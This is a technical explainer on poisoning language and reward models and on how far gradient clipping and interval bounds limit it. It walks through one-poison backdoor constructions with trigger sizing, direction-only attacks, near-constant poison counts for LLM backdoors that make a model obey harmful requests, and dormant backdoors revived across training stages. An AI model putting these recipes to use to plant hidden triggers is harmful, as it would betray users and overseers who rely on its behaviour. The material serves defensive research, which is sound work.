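In a two-layer network, the norm of each layer multiplies the change in the other. If both norms are 10 and each layer changes by 0.01, the score can change by up to about 0.2, which is 20 times the change in either layer. A network with one unit per layer reaches this limit, since 10 × 10 is 100 and 10.01 × 10.01 is about 100.2.

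In a network with K layers, a change in any one layer is multiplied by the norms of all the others. If every norm is s, the same argument gives S ≈ √K · s^(K−1) for small changes. With K = 30 and s = 2, S is about 2.9 billion. The best-case gap between a clean and a poisoned run, 0.00000094 in the earlier example, could then change a score by about 2,800. With s = 1, the same gap could change it by only about 0.000005.

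The figure of 2,800 is probably far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer stretches the change by its full norm. Suppose two layers sit above the one that changed. The lower layer multiplies a vector's two entries by 10 and 0.1, and the upper layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each has norm 10, so the formula gives a worst-case factor of 100, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged. The layers that rescale activations in language models also make the bound loose. They contain a small constant that prevents division by zero, and at a typical value of 10⁻⁶ the worst-case factor is 1,000 per layer. The bound has to include this factor even though it occurs only when the activations are close to zero.

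An engineer could instead measure the gradient of the score at the current parameters. In the summary pair from earlier, the difference between the two score gradients had length 10, so a parameter gap of 0.00000094 would change the score gap by roughly 0.0000094 at most. Like curvature measured along one run, this result is reassuring but isn't a guarantee, because it covers only one pair and one set of parameters.

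### Tracking a range for every parameter

Sosnin and colleagues avoid multiplying norms. Their method, also called Abstract Gradient Training, follows one particular training run and keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attack could produce. The attacker can't change the starting parameters, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate. The method works as follows:

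1. Each parameter's interval starts at its initial value, with zero width.
2. For each example in a batch, the algorithm computes the lowest and highest value that every unit in the network could take, given the current intervals. If the attacker can edit the example, its input or label becomes an interval too.
3. It does the same for the gradient computation, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each entry of the example's gradient.
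4. It combines these into bounds on the batch's average gradient. If the attacker can edit up to n examples, the upper bound is the sum of the ordinary upper bounds plus the n largest increases that editing could cause, divided by the batch size. The lower bound works the same way.
5. It updates both ends of every interval. The lower end moves by the largest possible average gradient, and the upper end by the smallest:

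$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\,G_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta\,G_L$$

6. After the last batch, it computes the range of outputs on a test input over all parameters in the final intervals. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

For a reward model, the last check could compare two responses, the accurate summary and the one with the invented quotation. If the accurate summary's lowest possible score were above the other's highest possible score, no allowed attack could reverse their ranking.

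When an attacker can make only small edits, step 4 gives finite bounds without clipping. But an arbitrary new example can have a gradient of any size, which would make the interval infinitely wide. In this case, Sosnin and colleagues clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The n replacement examples can then add at most nκ to each entry of the summed gradient. The guarantee covers only models trained with the same clipping.

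This is coordinate clipping, which *Abstract Gradient Training* uses instead of norm clipping because it suits interval arithmetic better. The same formula would cover norm clipping at radius C, since no entry of a clipped gradient can exceed C in magnitude. But bounding each entry separately ignores the limit on the gradient's overall length, so for a model with 650 parameters the intervals would allow a poisoned gradient of length 25C.

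### Why the intervals widen

A model with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − y)²/2 has the gradient θ − y. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between any two such models by 10%. But the interval gets 10% wider at every step, because its lower end moves by the gradient computed at its upper end, and vice versa. After 50 steps, the true gap has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size, while the interval has grown to 117 times its original width. This happens because the arithmetic treats the θ in the gradient and the θ being updated as if they could take different values. Intervals can therefore grow by the factor 1 + ηL from the earlier recurrence even when the loss is convex and real models converge.

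The bounds also widen for other reasons. Step 4 picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must use the same examples for all of them. It also allows n poisoned examples in every batch. One poisoned example appears only once in a single pass of 1,000 batches, but the method allows for 1,000 appearances. Sosnin and colleagues add that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with network depth and are especially loose for the usual loss function with many classes. Useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes over the data.

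*Abstract Gradient Training* measures how loose interval arithmetic is on a tiny problem, a classifier with 10 parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker may flip one label. The widths of the ten intervals add up to 339.7. An exact method, which solves an optimisation problem covering the whole training run, gives a total of 15.3, and each endpoint of its intervals is a value that some label flip actually produces. Interval arithmetic therefore overstates the total width 22-fold, even with ten parameters, but it takes about two seconds while the exact method takes 54 minutes.

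### What the method has certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested the interval method on four larger tasks:

| Task | What they trained | Batch size and passes | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000, one pass | An informative limit on the error even if the attacker slightly alters every record |
| Recognising handwritten digits | A classifier on 32 numbers per image | 60,000, three passes | A minimum accuracy under flipped labels |
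| Detecting disease in retinal scans | The final dense part of a small image network | 6,000, two passes | Accuracy no worse than before fine-tuning, with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch |
| Predicting steering angles | The dense layers of a driving network | 10,000, two passes | A limit on the error with, for example, 300 labels altered by up to 0.01 |

In the retinal experiment, only images of a rare disease were at risk. They made up half of each batch, so 600 wrong labels would affect a fifth of them. When the attacker could instead alter pixels by more than 0.02, changing about 500 images was enough to bring the certified accuracy below its starting level. In the digit experiment, the method gave stronger guarantees than an earlier technique for linear models when few labels were flipped, but a vote among 3,000 separately trained models always did better.

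These settings are far from language models. The electricity network has about 650 parameters, so a reward model with seven billion is about ten million times larger. The digit classifier trained for only three steps, because each batch was the whole dataset, whereas the preference run in the earlier examples took 3,000. The share of poisoned data is less of an obstacle, since one poisoned pair in a batch of 64 is 1.6%, well below the 10% of wrong labels in the retinal case. But a deeper network and a longer run would widen the intervals too much for that smaller share to help.

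*Abstract Gradient Training* includes the test closest to a language model, on a small network that classifies film reviews from the outputs of a frozen GPT-2. It uses the intervals to show that many predictions would stay the same if a few training reviews were replaced. Those predictions need less random noise to protect the reviewers' privacy. A reward model that adds a small trained layer to a frozen language model would have a similar structure.

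For networks this small, the extra computation is manageable. Sosnin and colleagues report 0.25 seconds per step instead of 0.12 on the electricity data, and 0.96 instead of 0.10 on the retinal scans. When they simulated attacks on the electricity network's parameters, the results stayed close to the clean run and well inside the intervals. The true effect of poisoning may therefore be much smaller than the certified limit, although these attacks were simple and better ones may exist.

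### What training on a single problem can do

Some reinforcement learning experiments show how much one example can change a policy if training repeats it often enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses per copy. A response received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO used these rewards to update the model.

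Training on the wind problem alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%. Training on a single geometry problem worked about as well as training on the wind problem. It raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the 1,209 problems, and its score on a test of easy science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%.

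The model learned to answer the training problem, which was about wind, within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for well over a thousand more. Late in the run, its responses to the training problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and mostly correct. Checking the model only on the training problem would have misled us about its behaviour elsewhere.

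Wang and colleagues also changed the label, which makes this partly an experiment on mislabelling:

| Training signal on the wind problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Original label, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More precise label, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong label the model could learn, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong label the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| No label, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

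The learnable wrong label did more harm than the one the model never guessed, presumably because it produced rewards the model could learn from. Even so, the model trained on the learnable wrong label scored 21 points higher than before training.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the approach to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, for 140 steps on one mathematics problem at a time, again copied 128 times per batch. They also tried putting the problem in the prompt without any training. The table gives accuracy in percent for a prealgebra problem, their best result among the school-mathematics categories listed here:

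| | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Computer science | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Problem shown in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 19.4 |
| Trained on the problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 29.2 |
| Trained on 1,389 selected problems | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 35.1 | 25.0 |
| Trained on about 8,000 problems | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 25.8 | 19.5 |

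The choice of problem mattered. A geometry problem gave an average of 23.8%, lower than the 1,389 selected problems did. Li and colleagues also had language models write a problem combining biology, chemistry and physics, which asked how many photons it takes to separate the strands of a piece of DNA. They report that it worked better than the individual problems from existing data. An attacker who can write new examples can likewise search for an unusually influential one.

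### Did the model already have these abilities?

Wang and colleagues conclude that training drew out reasoning ability that the base model already had. It is hard to see how a wind problem could teach a model biology. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 or 12.70 to the wind problem in 58% of 128 attempts. The bonus for varied output, which gave no information about which answers were right, raised its MATH500 score by 27 points in 20 steps. Part of the improvement came from format. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer.

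Li and colleagues' results partly support this reading. Showing the prealgebra problem in the prompt, which changes no parameters, accounts for more than half of the average gain and most of the gain in biology. But in mathematics it added only 2 points, while training added 18. Wang and colleagues also found that the wind problem improved more than the model's formatting. These extra gains could still come from abilities the model already had but that neither the prompt nor the bonus brought out, so the experiments don't show how much the model learned.

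The gains also depend on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, improved by only 1.5 points on average after training on the wind problem, compared with 17.8 points for the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math.

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, one example is more likely to cause broad harm when the model can already produce the harmful behaviour than when it would have to learn it. For instance, a base model trained on internet text can already invent quotations. The claim about harm is an extrapolation, because both experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and neither tried to bring out harmful behaviour.

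### Why one poisoned example has far less influence

The wind problem was the only training example in these experiments, so no other examples pulled the model in a different direction. Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step, or about 15,000 over the 1,860 steps it took to reach the 74.0% score. The model wrote new responses at every step, so the same problem kept producing new gradients.

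With batches of 64 and per-example clipping, one poisoned preference pair among 64,000 contributes at most 1/64 of a full-length clipped step per pass, or about 0.05 steps over three passes. With the same clipping radius and plain gradient descent, 15,000 updates on a single problem could total 15,000 full-length steps, about 300,000 times as much. Per-example clipping would do little to limit this, because every example in the batch is a copy of the same problem.

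Thousands of updates can add up to a large parameter change, so the experiments don't show that a small one is enough to alter behaviour broadly. But they show that the effects of one example can spread far beyond its subject, so a test on similar prompts could miss much of the damage.

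## What can an attacker do when magnitude is capped but direction is free?

Clipping does not change a gradient's direction, so an attacker can still choose which way a poisoned example pushes the model. The push has the most effect in directions where no honest example opposes it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the attacker's answer.

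### How one example plants a backdoor

The theorem concerns a linear classifier with parameters f, which answers 1 if ⟨f, x⟩ is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2 + \gamma\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i\langle f,x_i\rangle\big)$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The terms in the sum are hinge losses. A hinge loss pulls on f with constant force until its example scores at least 1 on the correct side, and then stops. The number γ weights the losses against the ridge penalty. (Peinemann and colleagues write it as C, which here is the clipping radius.)

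The attacker picks a direction $u$ and adds one example, $x_p = \ell u$, with label 1. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor by adding a multiple of $x_p$ to an input. The attacker needs to know the dataset's size, the training settings, and the ranges of the clean inputs and the model's outputs, but doesn't need to know any individual clean example.

Suppose training ended with the poison still scoring below 1, so that its hinge loss was still pulling. Measured along $x_p$, that pull is γℓ². The ridge penalty resists with ⟨f, $x_p$⟩, which is less than 1. Each of the N clean examples resists with at most γτRℓ, where R is the greatest length of a clean example and τ is the largest absolute cosine between u and any of them. If γℓ² exceeds 1 + γNτRℓ, the poison outweighs everything else put together, so training can't have ended there. Solving for ℓ gives the theorem's condition:

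$$\ell \;>\; \tfrac12\Big(N\tau R+\sqrt{N^2\tau^2R^2+4/\gamma}\Big)$$

A poison this long must end up with a score of at least 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, adding B copies of $x_p$ to any input raises its score to zero or above, so the model outputs 1.

The required length grows with N because every clean example might slightly counteract the poison. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction overlaps only slightly with any one example, but the overlaps add up. With 10,000 clean examples of length 1 and 768 features each, there is a 99% chance that a random direction's cosine with every example is below about 0.175. The formula then gives a poison length of 1,750. This is very pessimistic because it assumes that all 10,000 examples counteract the poison as much as possible, when usually many of their effects cancel.

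If the clean data have no component along the direction u, as with a pixel that is black in every training image, then τ is zero and the condition becomes ℓ > 1/√γ. With γ = 1, a poison just longer than 1 works regardless of the number of clean examples. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that in this case the poisoned model's predictions on clean inputs are identical to the clean model's, so testing on clean data can't reveal the backdoor.

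The attack was tested on seven datasets, with linear models and small ReLU networks. The training sets ranged from 1,000 handwritten digits to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example made the model give the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger, on average over ten random splits of the data. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases and not noticeably in others.

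The poisons were also much shorter than the theorem requires. On a spam dataset with about 2,000 training emails, neither the poison nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean example. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times as long as that image. Peinemann and colleagues tested the unused direction by adding a feature that was zero in all the clean data. The clean and poisoned linear models then made predictions that agreed to two decimal places on 100 clean test inputs.

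### The same attack with clipped gradients

The theorem assumes that training doesn't clip. Suppose instead that training clips each example's hinge gradient at C = 0.5 but doesn't clip the ridge penalty's gradient. Let γ = 1, and let the poison have length 1 in an unused direction.

Clean examples don't affect w, the model's weight in that direction, so only the ridge penalty and the poison do. The penalty pulls w towards zero with force w, and the poison pushes it up with force 1, which clipping cuts to 0.5. Training therefore settles at w = 0.5, where the poison scores only 0.5 and its loss still pushes w up. Without clipping, w would reach 1.

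If clean scores lie within 2 of zero, a trigger of length 4 adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to any of them, which is enough to make the model answer 1. Without clipping, a length of 2 would be enough, so the attacker makes up for the halved imprint by doubling the trigger's length. At C = 0.05 the trigger would need a length of 40, but gradient clipping doesn't limit the inputs someone can give the finished model.

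The attacker can't make the imprint larger by writing a longer poison. For a poison of length ℓ, the weight settles at the smallest of ℓ, C and 1/ℓ. With C = 0.5, every length from 0.5 to 2 gives a weight of 0.5, and a poison longer than 2 gives less because its hinge loss reaches zero sooner.

The result also agrees with the earlier ridge limit, which becomes C/(Nλ) when the attacker adds an example instead of replacing one. The objective here sums the losses instead of averaging them, which corresponds to Nλ = 1 and a limit of 0.5. The attack reaches this limit exactly, so no better analysis could lower it.

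So the ridge penalty matters as much as the clip. With 10,000 examples, Nλ = 1 means λ = 0.0001, the weakest penalty in the earlier table. At λ = 0.01, the same clipped poison leaves a weight of only 0.005, and the trigger needs a length of 400. Batch clipping, which clips the gradient of the whole objective, wouldn't help here. Training would still move toward w = 1, because that gradient vanishes at the same parameters with or without the clip.

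The numbers are nearly the same for a reward model. If the two responses in a preference pair differ by a vector of length 1 in the unused direction, the Bradley-Terry gradient starts at length 0.5 and then shrinks, so clipping at 0.5 never changes it. The weight settles at about 0.40. But the trigger must distinguish the two responses. A phrase in the prompt is shared by both, so it cancels out of a linear model's score gap unless the features combine prompt and response.

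### What feature clipping adds

The long trigger works because the model accepts feature vectors of any length. Clipping them to length 1, during training and afterwards, limits the component along the unused direction to at most 1. Since gradient clipping has kept the poisoned weight to 0.5, that component can contribute at most 0.5 to any score.

Suppose a bad response has clean features of length 1 and a score of −2, and the attacker adds a trigger to it:

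| Trigger length | Features clipped? | Clean model's score | Poisoned model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | No | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Yes | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | No | −2 | 48 |
| 100 | Yes | −0.02 | 0.48 |

With clipped features, the two models never differ by more than 0.5 on the same input, but the sign of the score still flips. Clipping shrinks the rest of the features along with the trigger, and rescaling an input can't change the sign of a linear score with no constant term. So a classifier with its threshold at zero would still give the attacker's answer.

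A reward model is better protected because its scores are used to compare responses. Feature clipping keeps the bad response's score below 0.5 however long the trigger is, so an honest response that scores 1 still ranks higher. Without clipping, a long enough trigger raises the bad response's score above that of any honest response.

A reward shift of 0.5 may still be too large for a policy with a small KL weight. At β = 0.05, adding 0.5 to one response's reward multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With the stronger ridge penalty, where the poisoned weight is 0.005, the factor is 1.1, so the protection from feature clipping depends on how tightly the parameters are limited.

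A neural reward model learns its own features, so clipping them doesn't have this simple effect. An attacker would also need text that produces an unused direction, and a pretrained language model's features probably leave few directions entirely unused. A rare token's embedding is nearly unused, but it only helps the attacker if training updates it.

### Early tests of clipping as a defence

The dress-and-coat poisons that Hong and colleagues studied had gradients of unusual length and direction. They also ran some of the first tests of per-example clipping against poisoning, and found that it worked better against some attacks than others.

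In the one-shot attack, the attacker wants a trained classifier to misclassify one particular target. The attacker subtly alters one example so that the model represents it much like the target, but leaves its correct label in place. The defender then trains the model for 50 more passes over the original data plus this example. On a task that sorts customers into 100 types by their purchases, the attack succeeded 46.58% of the time against ordinary training. With clipping at 0.1, it succeeded 9.33% of the time, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, clipping at 0.1 cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost nearly half of its accuracy.

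Clipping did not stop attackers who could add several examples. On the purchase data, they succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping radius from 8 down to 0.1, but the average number of poisons they needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. A cap on each example should have roughly this effect, since five capped gradients that point the same way add up to one five times as long.

Hong and colleagues also tried a stronger attack by Steinhardt and co-workers, which aims to lower overall accuracy. It added 4,320 poisoned images to the 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats. Accuracy fell by 17.8% with ordinary training and by 21.7% with clipping at 2, so clipping made the damage worse. Of the poisoned images, 3,970 were copies of a single coat image. Identical examples have identical gradients, so their effects add up in full. Hong and colleagues regard these poisons as unrealistic, and a filter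 for duplicates would catch the copies.

### Attacks that aim only at direction

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that relies only on the gradient's direction. Suppose an attacker wants a future model to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. Adding the photograph to the training data with the label "dog" would work, but a person checking the labels would notice. The attacker instead makes tiny changes to many real dog pictures, whose labels stay correct, until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled otter's would. Ordinary training on these pictures then also teaches the model to classify the otter as a dog.

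The attack measures how well the training gradient matches the attacker's gradient by the cosine between them, which ignores their lengths. Geiping and colleagues chose cosine because gradient lengths vary too much during training to match throughout. A cap on length should do little to weaken the attack, since it never relied on length, though they didn't design it to evade clipping. They also prove that the loss on the attacker's goal falls at every step where the cosine is positive, provided the step is small enough.

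An attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. A new network trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the target image 80% of the time.

That is still more than 500 images. If every altered image has a clipped gradient of length C and a cosine of 0.2 with the attacker's goal, each one pushes towards that goal a fifth as hard as a mislabelled copy of the otter, and 500 of them push as hard as 100 copies. The limit on one example still holds under this attack, but we can conclude little from it about the effect of 500 coordinated examples.

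### How many poisons does a language model need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents, by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

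The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

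This is less surprising because the best-case limit for a whole training run, 2ηCE/B per poisoned example, doesn't depend on the dataset size N. Adding clean data makes the run longer, but it doesn't undo a push that has already happened unless the clean examples push in the opposite direction.

When Souly and colleagues packed more poisons into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the attack depends on how many successive steps include poison. The Adam optimizer may explain this, because it largely cancels the size of a gradient, so ten poisons in one batch may move a parameter little further than one. Under plain gradient descent with per-example clipping, the limit on the total movement from ten poisons is the same however they are spread across batches. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which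 switched the model's language from English to German.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number: 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. On its own, this comparison would also fit an attack that had already reached its full effect at 2,000. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models pick up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. A number of poisoned examples that fails today could therefore be enough for a larger model.

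These findings are mildly reassuring about a single example, since even 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. But Souly and colleagues used simple poisons and didn't search for the most damaging ones, so they haven't shown that 100 cleverly written documents would fail.

A guarantee for one poisoned example also weakens quickly as the attacker poisons more. In the earlier linear example with λ = 0.01, one flipped preference can change a response's probability by a factor of at most 2.2, while ten can change it by a factor of up to exp(8), or about 3,000.

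### Poison in more than one training stage

The one-example limits come from comparing two runs that start from the same parameters. That assumption fails if someone has already poisoned an earlier stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied models trained first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with DPO or PPO. The attacker replaced some refusals of harmful requests in the fine-tuning data with harmful answers and added a trigger phrase to those prompts. In the preference data, the attacker added the same phrase to some prompts and flipped their labels.

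Poisoning the fine-tuning data worked at first, but clean DPO or PPO afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. The backdoor was dormant, though, and a little poison in the next stage woke it up. These are the results for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
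| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages refer to different datasets, so adding them up doesn't give a number of examples. There were 4,500 refusal examples, and 0.5% of them is only about 22.

With PPO, the two stages depended on each other more strongly. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Together they restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

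The formula for the optimal policy suggests why a reward error has more effect when the reference policy is also poisoned. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then normalizes, so errors in the reference and the reward also multiply. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, and a poisoned reward model adds 0.5 to its score. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to only 0.015%. If poisoned fine-tuning has already raised the reference probability to 1%, the same reward error raises it to 60%. A practical reason is that PPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy sometimes produces it.

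A proven limit for the reward model therefore covers only one factor in this product, and the reference policy needs its own limit. In the recurrence for a whole run, the gap between the two models would start at whatever size the earlier stage left it, and clipping in the later stage doesn't shrink it.

Sanderson and colleagues found that a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO could no longer revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to survive.

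### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, which contain no German, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of them. The copy never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael.

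Next they added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | What they measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
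| Outdated bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, under a prompt that asks for it | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean data have to resemble the poisoned data. In the digit experiment, the clean data that worked were unpatched pictures of the same digits the attacker had poisoned. Adding the same number of pictures of other digits reduced the effect to 6.2%.

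Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on direction. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model could link German to either. The task is the much larger feature, so regularisation favours linking German to it, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, so they oppose the poison in the task's direction and leave the name's direction as the only one where the poison is unopposed.

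Their regression model puts this into a formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger does:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisons and no clean data, the share is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. With a single poison, the share stays below 0.07%, however much clean data there is. The effect also needed many poisons in the experiments, about 500 for Qwen3-8B.

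The optimizer also matters. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never learned to respond in German to the trigger name when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. In the bird experiment, the model trained with plain gradient descent learned the persona but didn't link it to the name.

A proved limit on one example's influence still holds, because it must hold whatever the other examples are. But a measurement of that influence applies only to the dataset tested. An engineer who trains with and without a suspicious example and sees no difference should therefore repeat the test after adding clean data of the same kind.

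## Does clipping protect against honest labelling errors?

Nobody chooses honest labelling errors to do damage, but they usually far outnumber poisoned examples. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite studies that found 20–40% noise in preference datasets. At 25%, a dataset of 64,000 pairs has 16,000 wrong labels, so limiting the effect of any one pair gives little protection. More data doesn't help either, because the share of wrong labels doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

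### Why a wrong label keeps pulling

A pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry gradient is one minus the probability that the model assigns to its label. If a reward model scores an accurate summary 4 points above one with an invented quotation, the correct label has a weight of 1 − σ(4) = 0.018. If the labeller clicked the wrong button, the weight is 0.982, about 55 times as large, and it stays near its maximum of 1 for the rest of training.

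A clip that halves the larger weight still leaves it about 27 times the smaller one. To make the two equal, the clip would have to cap every weight at 0.018, which would shorten the gradient of any similar pair whose label the model gives a probability below 98.2%.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if a fraction q of the labels favour a response, the reward gap that DPO learns settles at log(q/(1 − q)). If honest labellers would pick the accurate summary 98.2% of the time, the gap is 4. If labelling errors flip a random fifth of the labels, q drops to 78.9% and the gap to 1.3. Capping each example's gradient weight at 0.5 raises the gap to 1.9.

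Clipping helps a little here, though the ranking was correct even without it. But the formula assumes the model can set each gap separately. When pairs share parameters, wrong labels can do more harm.

### A dataset that defeats clipping

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that clipping can fail to protect even a linear model against wrong labels. When training uses one example at a time, clipping amounts to training on a Huberised loss, much as Song and colleagues found. This loss limits the influence of a wrong label, but because it is convex, that influence doesn't shrink as the model disagrees more strongly with the label.

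Their proof uses a dataset that Long and Servedio designed in 2010 to defeat convex losses. It works equally well as a set of preference pairs for a linear reward model, where d is the feature difference between the better and the worse response:

| Kind of pair | d | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Long | (1, 0) | 1/4 |
| Puller | (1/24, 5/24) | 1/4 |
| Penaliser | (1/24, −1/24) | 1/2 |

The parameters θ = (1, 0) rank every pair correctly, and training on clean labels also produces a correct ranking. If each label is flipped with a probability of 20%, the wrong labels on the long pairs limit the first parameter to about 1.6. The other pairs have such small features that this value barely separates their responses, so their ranking depends on the second parameter. The pullers push that parameter up harder than the penalisers push it down. The loss is lowest at about θ = (1.60, 3.15),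 where the penalisers have a score gap of −0.065 and the model ranks half of all pairs backwards, which is no better than guessing.

Capping the weight at 0.27 moves the solution to about (3.0, 7.8), which still misclassifies the penalisers. Menon and colleagues prove that a dataset of this kind exists for every cap.

The proof caps only the weight, which is equivalent to norm clipping if every d has the same length. Here the lengths range from 0.06 to 1, so the two differ. Clipping the whole gradient at 0.27 affects only the pairs with long d, which caused the failure, and the solution becomes about (3.5, 3.0), which ranks every pair correctly. Clipping at 0.5 does not prevent the failure.

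The failure at 0.27 returns if we give every pair a third feature, with a random sign, that brings d up to length 1. The best model ignores this feature because it carries no information, but capping the weight and clipping the gradient are now the same operation. So norm clipping can help when the harmful gradients are unusually long, but wrong labels don't necessarily produce long gradients.

Menon and colleagues add that real data are probably kinder than this worst case.

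### Clipping only the base loss

The Bradley-Terry loss first turns the score gap into p, the probability of the given label, and then takes −log p, the base loss. By the chain rule, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{p}\times p(1-p) = 1-p$$

When the model gives a label a probability p close to zero, p(1 − p) is also close to zero, but the large factor 1/p cancels this. Menon and colleagues cap 1/p at a threshold τ. With τ = 2, the wrong label at a gap of 4 has a weight of 0.035, only about twice the correct label's 0.018. The wrong label's weight shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

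When label errors are random and equally likely for every label, the best model for clean data provably has a loss on the noisy data within a fixed amount of the lowest possible. This guarantee is modest because the fixed amount isn't zero and a small excess loss doesn't ensure correct rankings.

On a slightly blurred version of the Long and Servedio data with 45% wrong labels, the new loss often gave near-perfect accuracy while the ordinary and Huberised losses did badly. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, couldn't reproduce this result at 45%. At 20% their results almost matched the original, with the new loss right every time and the other two at chance. They also found that the original paper had misreported its thresholds. The published Huberised threshold of 1 would have had no effect, because the weight never exceeds 1.

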